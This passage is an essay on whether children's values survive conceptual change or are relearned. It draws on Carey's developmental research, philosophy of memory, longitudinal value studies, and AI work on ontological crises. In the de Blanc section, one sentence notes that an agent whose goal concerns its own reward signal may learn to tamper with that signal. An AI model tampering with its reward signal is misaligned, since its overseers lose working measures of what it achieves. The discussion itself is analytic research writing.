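# Did the Value Persist or Was It Learned Again? Reading the Evidence from Child Development

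## What happens to a child's values when the child's concepts change?

Children care about things long before they understand them as adults do. A four-year-old may love the family cat and hate to see it hurt, while holding ideas about life, death and bodies that no adult around her shares. Those ideas change over the next few years, some of them thoroughly, yet many adults still care about much of what they cared about as small children. This raises the question of whether the early value survived the change in concepts (persistence) or the older child acquired it afresh (relearning). Psychologists have studied children's concepts for about a century and have also studied the stability of values, but mostly as separate subjects. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently become interested in the question too, because a machine may also come to think in new concepts.

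### Values, beliefs and wishes

A value is a lasting disposition to care about something and to choose accordingly. A passing wish for ice cream is too brief to be a value. A belief that something is good is not a value either.

The philosopher Robbie Kubala (2017) argues in *Valuing and Believing Valuable* that people can believe something is valuable without valuing it, and the reverse. Someone can judge the Icelandic sagas to be great literature and have no emotional stake in them. To illustrate the reverse, Kubala imagines Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European Cup, Rafael starts watching the matches in pubs, learns about the German players, and feels frustrated when Spain scores in the final. He finds his frustration perfectly fitting, but still doesn't think football is a worthy pursuit. Kubala concludes that Rafael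 values football anyway, because he has the emotions, considers them appropriate, and treats football as a reason for doing things. This distinction is useful for studying children, since a four-year-old may care a great deal about an animal and have no opinion about what is worth caring about.

Philosophers also disagree about whether valuing something is more than having certain dispositions. *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) describes Barak, once an attentive partner to Abby, who has become so depressed that he no longer responds to her joys or troubles or gives her needs any weight. He still sincerely says that he values the partnership. On what Jahn and Beck call the surface account, valuing is just having the right dispositions to act, feel and deliberate, so Barak no longer values the partnership. On the layer account, valuing is an underlying mental state that represents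 the thing as valuable, and the dispositions are only its usual effects, so Barak may still value the partnership.

The definition above is closer to the surface account. It lets an observer say that a child has the same value at two ages if she cares and chooses in the same way at both. But it doesn't specify which internal state produces the caring at each age, and two different states could produce the same behavior.

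### How concepts change

In *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, the developmental psychologist Susan Carey (1988) describes what happened after she claimed in a talk that preschool children do not realise that all animals have babies. Barbara Dosher doubted this and asked her four-year-old son, who said yes, pigeons have baby pigeons and dogs have baby dogs. When she asked about worms, he thought for a long time and answered that worms have short worms. He explained that babies are small, helpless versions of bigger creatures and need the bigger ones to look after them, whereas a worm can do so little that a small one is hardly worse off than a large one. He said his mother could call short worms babies if she liked, but then she might as well call small rocks baby rocks.

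Carey explains this by claiming that the boy has a different concept of a baby, which is a stronger claim than that he has a false belief about worms. When a two-year-old who does not distinguish collies from poodles learns the breeds, she adds facts and can go on using the concept *dog* as before. Conceptual change, by contrast, restructures the concepts a person thinks with, and some of the old concepts no longer have a use.

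Differentiation is one form of conceptual change, in which a single concept splits. Carey's historical example is the seventeenth-century experimenters of the Academy of Florence, who had one concept where physics now has two, heat and temperature. When a cup of water at 80 degrees Fahrenheit is mixed with a cup at 100, the amounts of heat add up, but the temperature averages out to 90. After the chemist Joseph Black separated the two quantities, no later theory used the combined concept.

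Young children also use the phrase "not alive" differently from adults. When researchers ask preschool children for examples of things that are not alive, the children name George Washington, a dead grandfather, monsters or pictures, but not tables. Carey's daughter Eliza, at about three years and eight months, found it funny that statues are not alive and yet you can see them, because her grandfather was not alive and she could not see him. Eliza had a single concept that covered both *dead* and *inanimate*, so an adult hears her as confusing the two. Children split this concept only later.

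In coalescence, two concepts merge. Preschool children, on Carey's account, understand animals as beings that act, much as people do, and group plants with rocks as things that do nothing. By about ten, they have merged animals and plants into a new concept, *living thing*, which had no role in their earlier thinking. The new concept centers on a body whose parts keep it going. In *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, Carey (2000) reports that newer work puts the shift nearer to seven or eight. She also explains that a preschooler who insists that cars are alive holds a true belief about cars, in terms of a concept of life that adults no longer have.

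Not everyone accepts that the break is so deep. Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, names Jerry Fodor, Steven Pinker and John Macnamara among the theorists who hold that development is continuous. Other psychologists credit preschoolers with a simple biology from the start, which would make the later change smaller. Shtulman and Lombrozo (2016), in *Bundles of Contradiction*, raise a different objection, that old concepts often survive beside the new ones. Still, what children say is well established. Jean Piaget reported in 1929 that young children call the sun, the wind or cars alive, and researchers have repeated the finding hundreds of times.

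### A girl who minds hurting living things

In a hypothetical case where the concepts follow Carey's account, a five-year-old girl dislikes hurting living things. She takes "alive" to mean moving by itself, so she counts the cat, beetles and the wind as alive, but not the oak in the garden. At eleven, she takes "alive" to mean having a working body, so she now counts the oak but not the wind. She still dislikes hurting living things.

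That last sentence is in adult language, but if Carey is right, nobody can put the five-year-old's thought into adult words without explaining what "living" meant to her. Many of the things she would spare are the same at both ages, including the cat and the beetles, but some borderline cases differ. Whether this is one value or two similar ones depends on how much weight one gives to those cases.

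A study of real children comes close to the example and complicates it. Villarroel (2013), in *Environmental judgment in early childhood*, interviewed 118 children aged four to seven in three schools in the Basque Country. In one task, the children compared pictures of damage to plants (a foot about to come down on a flower, a knife carving a heart into a tree trunk) with pictures of bad manners (nose-picking, eating soup fast enough to splash the table) and said which was worse. In another, they sorted photographs into living and non-living things. The table gives the share of children who judged the damage worse in both comparisons and the share who sorted both the tree and the flowers as living.

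| Age group | Damage to plants worse, both times | Both plants sorted as living |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 60% | 34% |
| 5–6 | 60% | 50% |
| 6–7 | 63% | 79% |

Guessing would produce about 25 per cent in either column, so the youngest children sorted plants hardly better than chance. Their judgement of the damage was well above chance and barely differed from the oldest group's. Villarroel found no sign that this judgement depended on the concept, and suggests that quick, unconscious emotional reactions may produce it.

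Each age group consisted of different children, and they only judged pictures, which does not establish a lasting disposition to care. A rule such as "don't step on the flowers" would be enough to explain their answers. But the result raises a possibility that the story of the girl leaves out. A child's concern for living things may not depend on the concept *alive*, in which case a change in that concept would not affect the concern.

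### When a goal loses its terms

The same problem takes a sharper form in the theory of artificial agents. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent with an ontology, meaning a model of what exists and how it behaves, and a utility function, which assigns each state of that model a number for how desirable it is. De Blanc asks what happens to the utility function when the agent adopts a better model. Suppose an agent learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature means the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic, or do not appear at all, its goal no longer refers to anything in its model. An agent is in an ontological crisis when its goals use terms that its new model of the world does not contain.

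De Blanc proposes translating the new model's states into the old model's. Let U be the utility function on the old model, and let φ map each new state to the old state it most resembles, or to a probability distribution over several old states. The agent can then value a new state s at U(φ(s)), the utility of its counterpart in the old model. To choose φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's behaviour and sensor readings as accurately as possible.

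In a small example of the method, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five locations. The best map that de Blanc's program found matched the two new ends with the old ends and divided the new middle location about equally between the two old inner ones. The right end kept its value of 1 and everything else stayed at 0, as one would hope. De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, covers only models with a finite number of states, and becomes unworkable for large ones.

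For the girl, the recipe matches the oak, as she understands it at eleven, to the nearest thing she recognised at five. That would be something like a rock, because to a five-year-old an oak just stands there. The wind still moves by itself. This translation would leave her indifferent to oaks and anxious not to hurt the wind, but at eleven she cares about oaks and doesn't worry about hurting the wind. So if her early value persisted, it did not do so by plain translation. It may have followed the word "alive" to its new meaning, or she may have learned to care about oaks after somebody told her about trees.

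An agent can also avoid the crisis altogether if its goal concerns only its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because the goal's terms then stay defined however its model changes. De Blanc dislikes this solution for machines, because their builders want results in the world and the agent may learn to tamper with the signal. He remarks, though, that humans and other animals partly work like this. If the girl minds because the cry of a hurt animal distresses her, her distress does not depend on a theory of life.

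De Blanc ends by observing that people face ontological crises too, and that someone should find out how they reinterpret their values. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, took this up with a thought experiment about a robot that collects spare change around the house. When a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics, the robot crashes, because its goal is defined in terms of coins and the new model contains only particles. People who learn physics do not crash. The proposed explanation is that they never really switch models, but keep thinking in terms of themselves, other people and inert matter, and use physics only when they need it. If so, people have only postponed the crisis.

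LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example, in which goals that rested on the old view become obsolete and the person has to rebuild them. Others on the forum doubt that this is much of a crisis, because someone who stops believing in gods still believes in people and matter and can still care about them.

### The argument from human continuity

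The dispute returned in 2026 with the LessWrong essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. It argues against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that there is no special difficulty in building an extremely intelligent agent with an arbitrary, even petty, goal. The essay argues, among other things, that an agent's goals are framed in terms of its ontology, which changes as the agent grows more intelligent, so its goals should change too. A machine devoted to paperclips would have to keep its concept of a paperclip coherent through repeated upheavals in its ontology.

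One commenter was surprised to hear that it is hard to keep the same values when one's concepts change. The commenter said humans do this easily. For example, physics undergraduates do not usually change their tastes in art or stop having sex after an introductory course in quantum mechanics. A second commenter replied that it depends on the change, since gaining or losing belief in an all-powerful and good creator can certainly change what a person wants. The essay's author asked whether a college course makes undergraduates orders of magnitude smarter. The first commenter answered that if people's goals change only after a great leap in intelligence, then the leap is responsible, not the change in concepts.

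That seems logically right, but the physics students are a poor example. Their taste in paintings never depended on atoms, so quantum mechanics doesn't undermine it. By de Blanc's definition, they are not in a crisis, while the believer who wanted above all to please God is. The two commenters therefore disagree less than they appear to, because each picked an example that suits their answer. The girl is a better test than the students, at least if her concern depends on what she thinks is alive.

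But even a perfect example would not complete the argument, which infers that a value survived a conceptual change because people had it before and after. The students still see paintings, talk to friends who like them, and have the bodies that made sex attractive in the first place. If the course had wiped out their tastes, all this might well have restored them by the end of term. The girl's surroundings could have restored her concern in the same way. It might have lapsed at about seven, when her idea of life had broken down, and her mother's talk in the garden and her own distress over an injured cat might then have built it up again. Or it might never have lapsed. Someone who interviewed her at five and again at eleven would write down the same answers either way.

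## What separates a value that persisted from one that was learned again?

The difference between a value that persisted and one that the girl learned again must lie in how the later value came about between the ages of five and eleven. Philosophers of memory have worked on a problem with the same structure since the 1960s. When someone correctly describes an event he lived through, they ask whether he remembers it or learned about it again afterwards.

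### Kent and Gray

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher posed the problem in their 1966 paper "Remembering". Kent has an accident and tells his friend Gray what he saw of it. Later, a blow to the head in a second accident destroys Kent's memory of a period that includes the first. Gray notices that Kent can't remember the first accident and repeats what Kent had told him about it. Kent eventually forgets that anyone told him, but he keeps the details. He can now describe the accident correctly, he was there, and he believes he remembers it, but Martin and Deutscher think he clearly doesn't.

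Their theory has to explain why not. Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, set out its three conditions. The person must represent the past thing with reasonable accuracy. He must have observed it himself (or had it, if it was something private like an itch). And his experience must have produced a state in him, or a series of states, that helps produce his present account. Kent meets the first two conditions, so whether he remembers depends on the third.

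Part of its purpose is to exclude lucky guesses. Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory?*, imagine Roger, who goes to a magic show, loses his memory in an accident and becomes prone to making up stories about his past. One of these stories happens to match the show in every detail. Roger isn't remembering, because the show did nothing to bring about his story. But if any causal link were enough, Kent would count as remembering, because if he hadn't seen the first accident, he could not have told Gray about it, and Gray could not have told him. So Martin and Deutscher require the link to run through a memory trace, a state that the experience left in the person and that has lasted. This excludes Kent, because the blow on the head destroyed his trace.

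Bernecker (2001) argues that no analysis of memory can do without traces, against Bertrand Russell's suggestion that a past experience might act directly on the present, years later, with nothing in between. The same assumption seems safe enough for values. If a child cares about animals at eleven because she cared about them at five, something in her must have lasted from one age to the other.

Martin and Deutscher also reject the idea that the link must simply stay inside the person's body. They describe a student who can't remember what he read in a chemistry book, so he inscribes it on his palm with a hot needle and reads the formulae by touch during the examination. The link stays inside his body, yet he doesn't remember the book. They also imagine creatures who receive a metal box at birth and can remember only while connected to it. These creatures remember as people do, without consulting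 the box, even though part of the machinery is outside their bodies. So being inside the person does not make something a trace. The girl's inborn distress at a cry of pain is inside her, but it isn't a trace of her early value because that value didn't leave it there.

### Reminders and replacements

People often remember with help. Sutton and Windhorst quote a couple trying to recall the two shows they saw on their honeymoon some fifty years before. Neither can think of the titles. When she mentions that John Hanson was in one of them, he says "Desert Song", and she recognises it at once. She gave him the actor's name, but the title came from him. Gray, by contrast, supplied everything that Kent now has.

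Michaelian and Robins explain that, for Martin and Deutscher, the amount of help does not decide whether someone is remembering. A person can be prompted a great deal and still remember, provided that a trace is also active. A prompt revives a trace or adds to it, whereas in relearning the outside source replaces the trace. One useful sign of remembering is that the person produces more than the source supplied. The student with the marked palm can repeat only what he wrote there. Suppose the girl's concern had lapsed at seven and her mother then showed her an injured hedgehog. If the girl immediately began to worry about beetles too, which nobody had mentioned, that would look more like a revived trace. It would not be proof, because a child who had newly learned to pity hedgehogs might extend the lesson to beetles by herself.

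Two refinements of the theory are useful for values, and the first concerns backup causes. Martin and Deutscher call a cause "operative" if it actually helped produce the result, even if something else would have produced the same result at the same moment without it. The girl's concern may have come from a trace, while her mother was ready to teach it to her again if the trace failed. The value would then have persisted, even though she would have had it anyway. So one has to ask whether the trace actually helped produce her concern, as well as whether she would still care without it.

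The other refinement concerns lasting states of the wrong kind. In a variation on Roger's story, a hypnotist at the magic show leaves him highly suggestible. While he is still in that state, a friend describes the show to him, and he accepts the description. The show left a lasting state in Roger that helped produce his account, but that state was suggestibility, not a record of the show. A girl might likewise keep a deep trust in her mother from early childhood, lose her concern for animals, and take it up again because her mother recommends it. Her concern would not have persisted, even though her lasting trust helped bring it back.

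### Can relearning be a way of remembering?

Causal theorists have tried to specify which causal links count as remembering. Bernecker requires contiguity, an unbroken chain of traces from the learning to the remembering. Robins (2016), in *Contiguity and the causal theory of memory*, objects that this requirement fails to exclude relearning and also wrongly excludes prompting. In the case of Kent and Gray, causes run without a gap from the accident through Kent's report, Gray's brain and Gray's retelling back to Kent, so requiring an unbroken chain does not by itself exclude Kent's relearning. A rule against information from outside the chain would also exclude the prompt in the wife's remark about John Hanson. Robins concludes that relearning and prompting are both ordinary causal relations, which seem deviant only to someone interested in remembering. Telling them apart therefore requires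 a fuller account of remembering, not a finer account of causation. Robins suggests that a person who remembers has kept the capacity to produce the representation, while a person who relearns has lost it and must acquire the information again.

Álvarez raises a more radical objection in *Remembering and relearning*, questioning whether remembering and relearning exclude each other at all. Most philosophers of memory assume they do, but Álvarez finds little basis for this assumption beyond intuition. Three current theories of memory do not support it.

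On the simulation theory, remembering means constructing a representation of an event from one's own past with a system that reliably represents such events accurately. The system may use what other people have said, and it needs no trace of the event. Kent's injury might make one doubt his system, so Álvarez offers a healthy case. An adult reports something that happened when he was three. He had forgotten it, as people naturally forget their first years, then his parents talked about it, and later he forgot that they had. If his system is reliable, a simulation theorist has no reason to deny that he remembers the event. Markus Werning's theory requires a trace, but one with almost no content, and allows that a vivid story can give the listener an indirect experience of the event. On that theory, Gray's retelling could leave a new trace in Kent, and Kent would then remember the event.

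Neither argument does much to weaken the distinction between persistence and relearning. Both extend the word "remember" to cover Kent, but his original trace is still gone and Gray still restored the account. For values, that loss and restoration are what matter, whether or not we call the result remembering.

Álvarez's remaining argument is more troublesome. Many psychologists and philosophers think of a trace as a pattern of connections that many experiences have shaped and that serves many memories. Someone who has been to many events with colleagues, talks, coffee and dinner may use the same pattern to recall a conference and a summer school. If that is how memory works, a retelling is one more experience that reshapes the pattern, and the original experience's contribution can't be distinguished from the rest. Robins argues in another article that such traces offer no way to track the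 causal history of an individual memory. The girl's concern may well be stored like this, in connections that each scolding and each encounter with a cat or beetle has adjusted a little. Then some of what produces her concern at eleven dates from when she was five and some does not, and perhaps nobody could separate the two even with full access to her brain.

### From memories to values

The trace condition applies fairly directly to values. A value persisted if the earlier value left behind a state that lasted through the conceptual change and helped produce the later value. This can be true even if the child was reminded of the value along the way. If the older child acquired the value afresh and would have done so without any such state, she relearned it.

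Other parts of the theory do not carry over to values. Kent's account of the accident can be right or wrong, but the girl's later concern does not describe an event, so the only question is how similar it must be to her earlier concern to count as the same value. Kent is also mistaken about himself when he says that he remembers, whereas relearning is not a defect in a value. A girl who lost her concern and learned it again cares just as genuinely as one who never lost it.

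New content is another difficulty. Michaelian and Robins report that Bernecker allows a memory to lose detail over time but not to gain any, so someone who once remembered getting a new bicycle may later remember only getting a gift. That rule would rule out persistence almost by definition for the girl, because her concern at eleven covers oaks, which it did not cover at five. A theory of persisting values has to allow the trace to acquire new objects as the concepts change. It must also explain how much can be new before the trace accounts for only a minor part of the value, and the philosophy of memory does not supply that explanation.

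The largest difference from memory is that a common value can easily come back by itself. Roger's invented story matches the magic show through a coincidence too unlikely to expect in real life. If a real person gave such a detailed and correct account, we would rightly infer that the show had something to do with it. But a child who lost her concern for animals could easily regain it without any influence from the earlier concern, since the cries of hurt animals would still distress her. A close match between past and present is therefore much stronger evidence of some causal link for memories than for common values, where it is weak.

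### Five histories of one adult

Suppose the girl is now thirty, dislikes hurting living things, and counts oaks as living things when asked. At least five different histories could have led her to these views.

In one explanation, she cares about oaks because she already cared about beetles as living things, and that concern extended to oaks when she came to think of them as alive too.

She may instead have lost the concern along with her old idea of life and learned it again from her mother, her friends and her school. This reteaching from outside corresponds to Gray's part in Kent's story.

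The source of relearning may also have been inborn. The sight of a wounded animal upset her at five and upset her again at eight, and on each occasion she built a concern for living things on top of the feeling, using whatever concepts she had. The two concerns resemble each other because they have a common cause, and the first did nothing to produce the second. (An inborn source explains her concern for oaks less well, since oaks do not cry.)

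The value may also have survived without transferring to the new concept. The child may have kept the old idea of life as self-movement alongside the new one, as there is evidence that adults do, with her concern still attached to the old idea. She says that oaks are alive but feels nothing when somebody saws into one. Only conflict items, such as the oak and the wind, where the two ideas give different answers, would reveal this.

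In the last history, the woman cared about some things at five and partly different things at thirty, and an observer picks out what they have in common and calls it the value she had all along. Stuart Armstrong raised this possibility in 2022 in an exchange with Alex Turner, a fellow AI alignment researcher. Turner held that people cope well with changes of ontology and that builders of AI should study how they do it. Armstrong offered contraception as a counterexample. People once seemed to value having children and enjoying sex as a bundle, and contraception let them keep the enjoyment without the children. Many would now say that this preserved what people really valued, but some still disagree, and Armstrong thinks a survey taken before contraception would have brought mixed answers. On this view, people call whatever survived their "true values" afterwards, though Armstrong allowed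 that they preserve something of what went before and adjust the rest. In an AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he called it trivial to extend the concept of a car to one in a slightly different colour, but said of extreme changes in ontology that it is "really not clear what to do".

Turner answered that the contraception story is probably wrong about the history. Turner thought the desires involved had grown out of different kinds of past reinforcement, not that people had cut a single value down to its pleasant half. Turner also wanted to understand the principles by which people learn values during their lives, not to copy how people happen to revise them. Turner thought the two were partly using words differently, including "values".

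The reply is fair about mechanism, but it doesn't answer the charge of hindsight. If the woman had ended up caring about whatever can suffer, and had dropped both the oak and the wind, an observer could have said with equal confidence that she had cared about suffering all along. The obvious protection is to write down when she is five, before anyone knows how she turns out, what would later count as the same value. Turner's point helps because an observer can follow two desires separately if they have separate origins.

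Two thought experiments show how the histories differ. In the first, we erase everything the early value left behind when the child is seven. In the second, everyone stops teaching her about living things from that age on. The table gives the results for pure cases with no backup.

| History | Early state erased | Later teaching stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Carried trace | Concern disappears | Concern remains |
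| Reteaching from outside | Concern returns | Concern does not return |
| Inborn source | Concern returns | Concern returns |
| Old concept kept | Concern disappears | Concern remains, without the oaks |
| Continuity in hindsight | Depends on what counts as the same concern | Depends on what counts as the same concern |

### One correlation, two causes

Nobody can carry out these experiments on children. Psychologists usually measure a value in many children, measure it again years later, and calculate a correlation. A simple model shows that this correlation is weak evidence about the cause.

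Let V0 be a child's early value, V1 the later value and S the strength of the later sources, such as teaching or inborn feeling. Standardise all three, which means rescaling each so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Then suppose

V1 = a·V0 + b·S + error,

where the error is unrelated to V0 and S. The number a gives the contribution of the early value when the later sources are held fixed, and b gives the contribution of the sources when the early value is held fixed. V0 and S will usually be correlated as well. A mother who talks kindly about animals to a five-year-old will probably still do so six years later, and her talk helped to form the early value in the first place. Call this correlation r.

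For standardised variables, the correlation between V0 and V1 is the average of their product. Multiplying the equation by V0 and averaging over the children gives a·1 + b·r + 0, so

observed correlation = a + b·r.

The correlation is 0.49 if nothing persists and only the later sources have an effect (a = 0, b = 0.7 and r = 0.7, which gives 0.7 × 0.7), or if only the early value has an effect (a = 0.49 and b = 0). Every combination of a and b on the line between these two cases fits equally well. The table adds one intermediate case and keeps r at 0.7 throughout.

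| Case | a | b | Correlation of V0 with V1 | Correlation of S with V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning only | 0 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Persistence only | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

The last column helps distinguish the cases. By the same reasoning, the correlation of S with V1 is b + a·r, which differs from case to case, so a researcher who has measured S can solve the two equations for a and b. This works only if S is measured well, and even then a reflects more than the trace. It includes every route from the early value to the later one that bypasses S, such as a value still attached to the old concept, and it also reflects any source the researcher forgot to include.

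The model also describes differences between children, not the value any one child holds. An inborn feeling that was equally strong in everyone could recreate the same concern in every child without adding to the correlation, because a quantity that doesn't vary can't correlate with anything.

### Mixed cases and loops

Real histories probably mix persistence and relearning. Lai (2024), in *Relearning and remembering*, argues that the two processes differ only by degree. Lai imagines Otto, a patient with mild Alzheimer's, who looks up a museum's address in his notebook and is reminded of his first visit there. The notebook supplied the address, but his recollection of the visit came from his remaining memory. Lai sees no point in insisting that Otto is doing only one or the other, and would ask how far he is doing each. If any surviving memory were enough for remembering, Kent would count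 as remembering his accident as soon as he could recall the name of the street, which seems far too generous.

The same holds for values, up to a point. With a = 0.28 and b = 0.30, some of the later differences between children come from their early values and some from later sources, and we can calculate how much comes from each. But the model adds the two contributions, and the effect of a reminder isn't additive. Perhaps the injured hedgehog moves only girls who still have some of the concern they had at five, and that concern has no effect until they see a hedgehog. Both would then be necessary, so it would make no sense to ask what percentage of a girl's concern came from each.

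The early value can also help to create the later sources. In Robins's variant of the Kent case, which Álvarez retells, Pete rides a rollercoaster with his friend Peggy and loses his memory of it, and Peggy later tells him about the ride from her own point of view. Peggy was there, so her account doesn't depend on anything Pete told her, whereas Gray knew only what Kent had told him. Some parents are like Peggy and would have taught kindness to animals whatever their daughter was like. Others, more like Gray, give her animal books and take her to a farm because she was so fond of the cat at five. She then learns the concern again from the books and the farm after her old idea of life has gone.

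The numbers can be identical in the two families. Suppose that r = 0.7 entirely because fond children lead their parents to teach them more about animals, and that a = 0 and b = 0.7 as before. The early value now accounts for the whole correlation of 0.49, but only through the parents. It made a great deal of difference, since a girl indifferent to the cat would have had fewer books, but a researcher who measures the teaching perfectly will find a = 0 and might conclude that it made none. This is still relearning by the trace condition, as in Kent's case, because nothing in the girl herself preserved the value.

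Children also arrange some of their later learning themselves. A six-year-old who loves animals may beg for a dog until she gets one, and living with it will then reinforce that love for the next ten years. The trace of her early love for animals may have needed to last only until the dog arrived.

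## What can following the same children over years show?

Villarroel's three age groups consisted of different children, so they could not show whether any one child had kept a concern. A longitudinal study measures the same children repeatedly. It also records the early value before anyone knows the later one, which guards against hindsight. Psychologists have studied young children's values longitudinally mostly since 2010, when they first had a survey that a seven-year-old could answer.

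### How to ask a seven-year-old about values

Most of this research uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes ten basic values by the goals they express and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values serve similar goals, so a person can pursue them together, while values on opposite sides conflict. For example, someone who wants to obey rules and stay safe will often have to give up excitement and adventure. The ten values fall into four groups, which form two opposing pairs.

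| Group | Basic values | Opposing group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | universalism, benevolence | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | power, achievement | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | tradition, conformity, security | Openness to change |
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |

Universalism includes concern for the welfare of all people and of nature, so the girl's dislike of hurting living things would belong there.

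Adults usually fill in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes people by what matters to them and asks how similar each one is to the respondent. Döring, Schwartz and colleagues write in *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* that this is too hard for children under about ten, because it takes good reading and abstract thinking about personality. Younger children can use the Picture-Based Value Survey, which has twenty pictures, two for each value, of a character doing something that expresses the value. Typically, a researcher shows the class each picture on a large poster and reads its short caption aloud. Each child then sorts her own set into five levels, from very important to not at all important, with a fixed number of places at each level. When Döring and colleagues gave the survey to 3,088 children aged seven to eleven in six countries,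 the answers broadly followed Schwartz's circle, and the average ranking already resembled that of adults.

The survey asks children how they would like to be, which doesn't quite measure a value in the sense used here, because a child may put kindness at the top if she believes adults approve of it. Children's answers do have some connection with what they do, since *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* (Scholz-Kuhn, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that link children's reported values to sharing and helping. But universalism is much broader than concern for animals, and a girl might score high on it because she wants everyone to be able to join in at playtime. Sorting also forces a child to move one picture down whenever she moves another up, so her concern for nature can appear to weaken merely because she has come to like adventure more.

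### Three ways of staying the same

Rank-order stability is how closely children keep their positions relative to one another, usually reported as a correlation. Mean-level stability is whether the group, on average, finds a value as important as before. Structural stability is whether values still relate to one another in the same way, for example whether children who rank power high still tend to rank universalism low.

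A stable group average doesn't imply that children keep their rank order, or vice versa. Suppose three children score 3, 4 and 5 on universalism at age seven. If they score 2, 3 and 4 at ten, the average has fallen but the correlation between the two ages is a perfect 1. If they instead score 5, 4 and 3, the average is unchanged, but the correlation is −1 and two of the three children have changed a lot.

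Rank-order stability is the most direct evidence of persistence, because the other two can hold even when individual children lose their values. A child who replaced all her values would fit the circle as well as before, provided the new set was coherent. Averages are even less informative. Döring and colleagues explain the common ranking by the needs of social life, since every society depends on cooperation and raises its children accordingly. If they are right, a child who lost her early values would probably be taught much the same ranking again.

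*Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, a study of older children, gives an idea of how much this common ranking contributes. It reports rank-order correlations between 0.30 and 0.56 over three years, and also how closely each adolescent's whole profile of values matched her own earlier profile. The average match was 0.66, but only 0.45 for the distinctive part of the profile, which leaves out what adolescents typically have in common. A person's values can therefore look more stable than they are, because both her earlier and her later values resemble everyone else's.

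### Yearly visits in middle childhood

Cieciuch, Davidov and Algesheimer (2016), in *The Stability and Change of Value Structure and Priorities in Childhood*, gave the picture survey to 801 Polish children three times, a year apart. The children were seven to eleven at the first visit. The circle stayed the same, and the children's priorities were moderately stable. On average, though, conservation became less important and openness to change more important, while self-transcendence rose, dipped slightly and rose again.

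In *Middle childhood development in personal values*, Daniel, Misgav and Chomsky (2023) followed 298 children through four yearly visits, starting at an average age of seven years and three months. They found that the children's values shifted from conservation to openness. Rank-order stability was higher at older ages and lower over longer intervals.

We would expect this rise with age if early values left traces that became firmer as children grew, but also if the children's surroundings settled down, with the same school, friends and rules at home year after year. Some of the rise may also come from the survey. Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues cite evidence that children become more consistent in their choices among values between the ages of five and nine. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences rather than noise. If the reliability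 is the same at both visits and the noise is independent, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the reliability. With a true correlation of 0.6, a reliability of 0.5 gives an observed correlation of 0.30, and a reliability of 0.8 gives 0.48. Stability would appear to have grown by more than half, even though the children had only become more consistent at sorting the values.

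A more basic problem is that the picture survey does not test what a child means by "alive", although Carey puts the change in the concept of life at about age seven or eight, within the period both studies cover. The correlations therefore mix children whose concept changed between two visits with children whose concept changed earlier or had yet to change. Yearly visits would also miss a concern that lapsed in the autumn and returned by the following summer.

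### Do coherent values last longer?

Even without a test of concepts, researchers can measure how well each child's values fit together. Daniel, Döring and Cieciuch (2022), in *Development of Intra-Individual Value Structures in Middle-Childhood*, calculated a score for this from the picture survey. Their method places values and children as points on a map, with each child near the values she ranks high. The score measures how badly the child's ranking fits the map. A child who ranks power at the top and achievement at the bottom fits badly, because the two values are neighbours on the map and no point is close to one and far from the other.

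Among 4,615 children aged six to twelve in twelve countries, coherence was highest at nine and ten and lower at younger and older ages. The same pattern appeared in 629 Polish children followed over three yearly visits. These children seem to be a subset of the 801 above, so the two Polish results are not independent. Coherence rose in those who began at seven, stayed level in those who began at eight or nine, and fell in those who began at ten. Daniel, Döring and Cieciuch suggest that growing mental abilities help children set priorities, and that approaching adolescence then unsettles those priorities. They describe the effects as small.

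Whether a child's scores correlate from year to year matters more for persistence than the curve does. Among children who entered the study at seven or eight, the coherence of a child's values in one year had no association with their coherence in another. Among the older children, scores for neighbouring years did correlate. Either the organisation of values changes that much from year to year at around seven, or the score at that age is mostly noise.

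The choice between those readings affects how to interpret a larger study, *Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024). It combined thirteen longitudinal samples of children and adolescents from seven cultures, with 7,126 participants. The samples' average starting ages ranged from about six to the mid-teens. The less coherent a child's values were at the first visit, the more they tended to change afterwards. The pooled correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.40, depending on how the researchers measured coherence and change, and age made little difference.

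Daniel, Bardi and colleagues point out that their results do not identify a mechanism. Values that support one another may persist while isolated ones fall away. But the researchers also consider that children could take over a more coherent set of values from the people around them, in which case the new values have an outside source. Children changed more when they deviated from the pattern of their own sample than when they deviated from Schwartz's theoretical circle, which would fit this second explanation but doesn't prove it.

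Noise could produce the same correlation without any real change. A bored child who sorts the pictures at random will look incoherent the first time and will seem to have changed the next time, because her second random order differs from her first. Researchers use the same first set of answers to score coherence and as the baseline for measuring change, so carelessness on that day affects both. It is hard to say how much of the correlation this explains, but it could be a good deal in the youngest children, whose coherence scores in the Polish data did not predict their scores even a year later.

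### Sharing in preschool and kindness at twenty-three

The surveys begin at six or seven and rely on what children report. *Consistency and Development of Prosocial Dispositions* (Eisenberg, Guthrie and colleagues, 1999) describes a study that began earlier and recorded what children did. Observers visited a preschool over six to eleven weeks and watched each four- or five-year-old for at least 70 two-minute periods. They noted when a child shared something she had, or helped or comforted someone, and whether she did it spontaneously or because another child had asked. The project eventually covered eleven sessions, the last at age 23 to 24, and retained 32 of the original 37 children.

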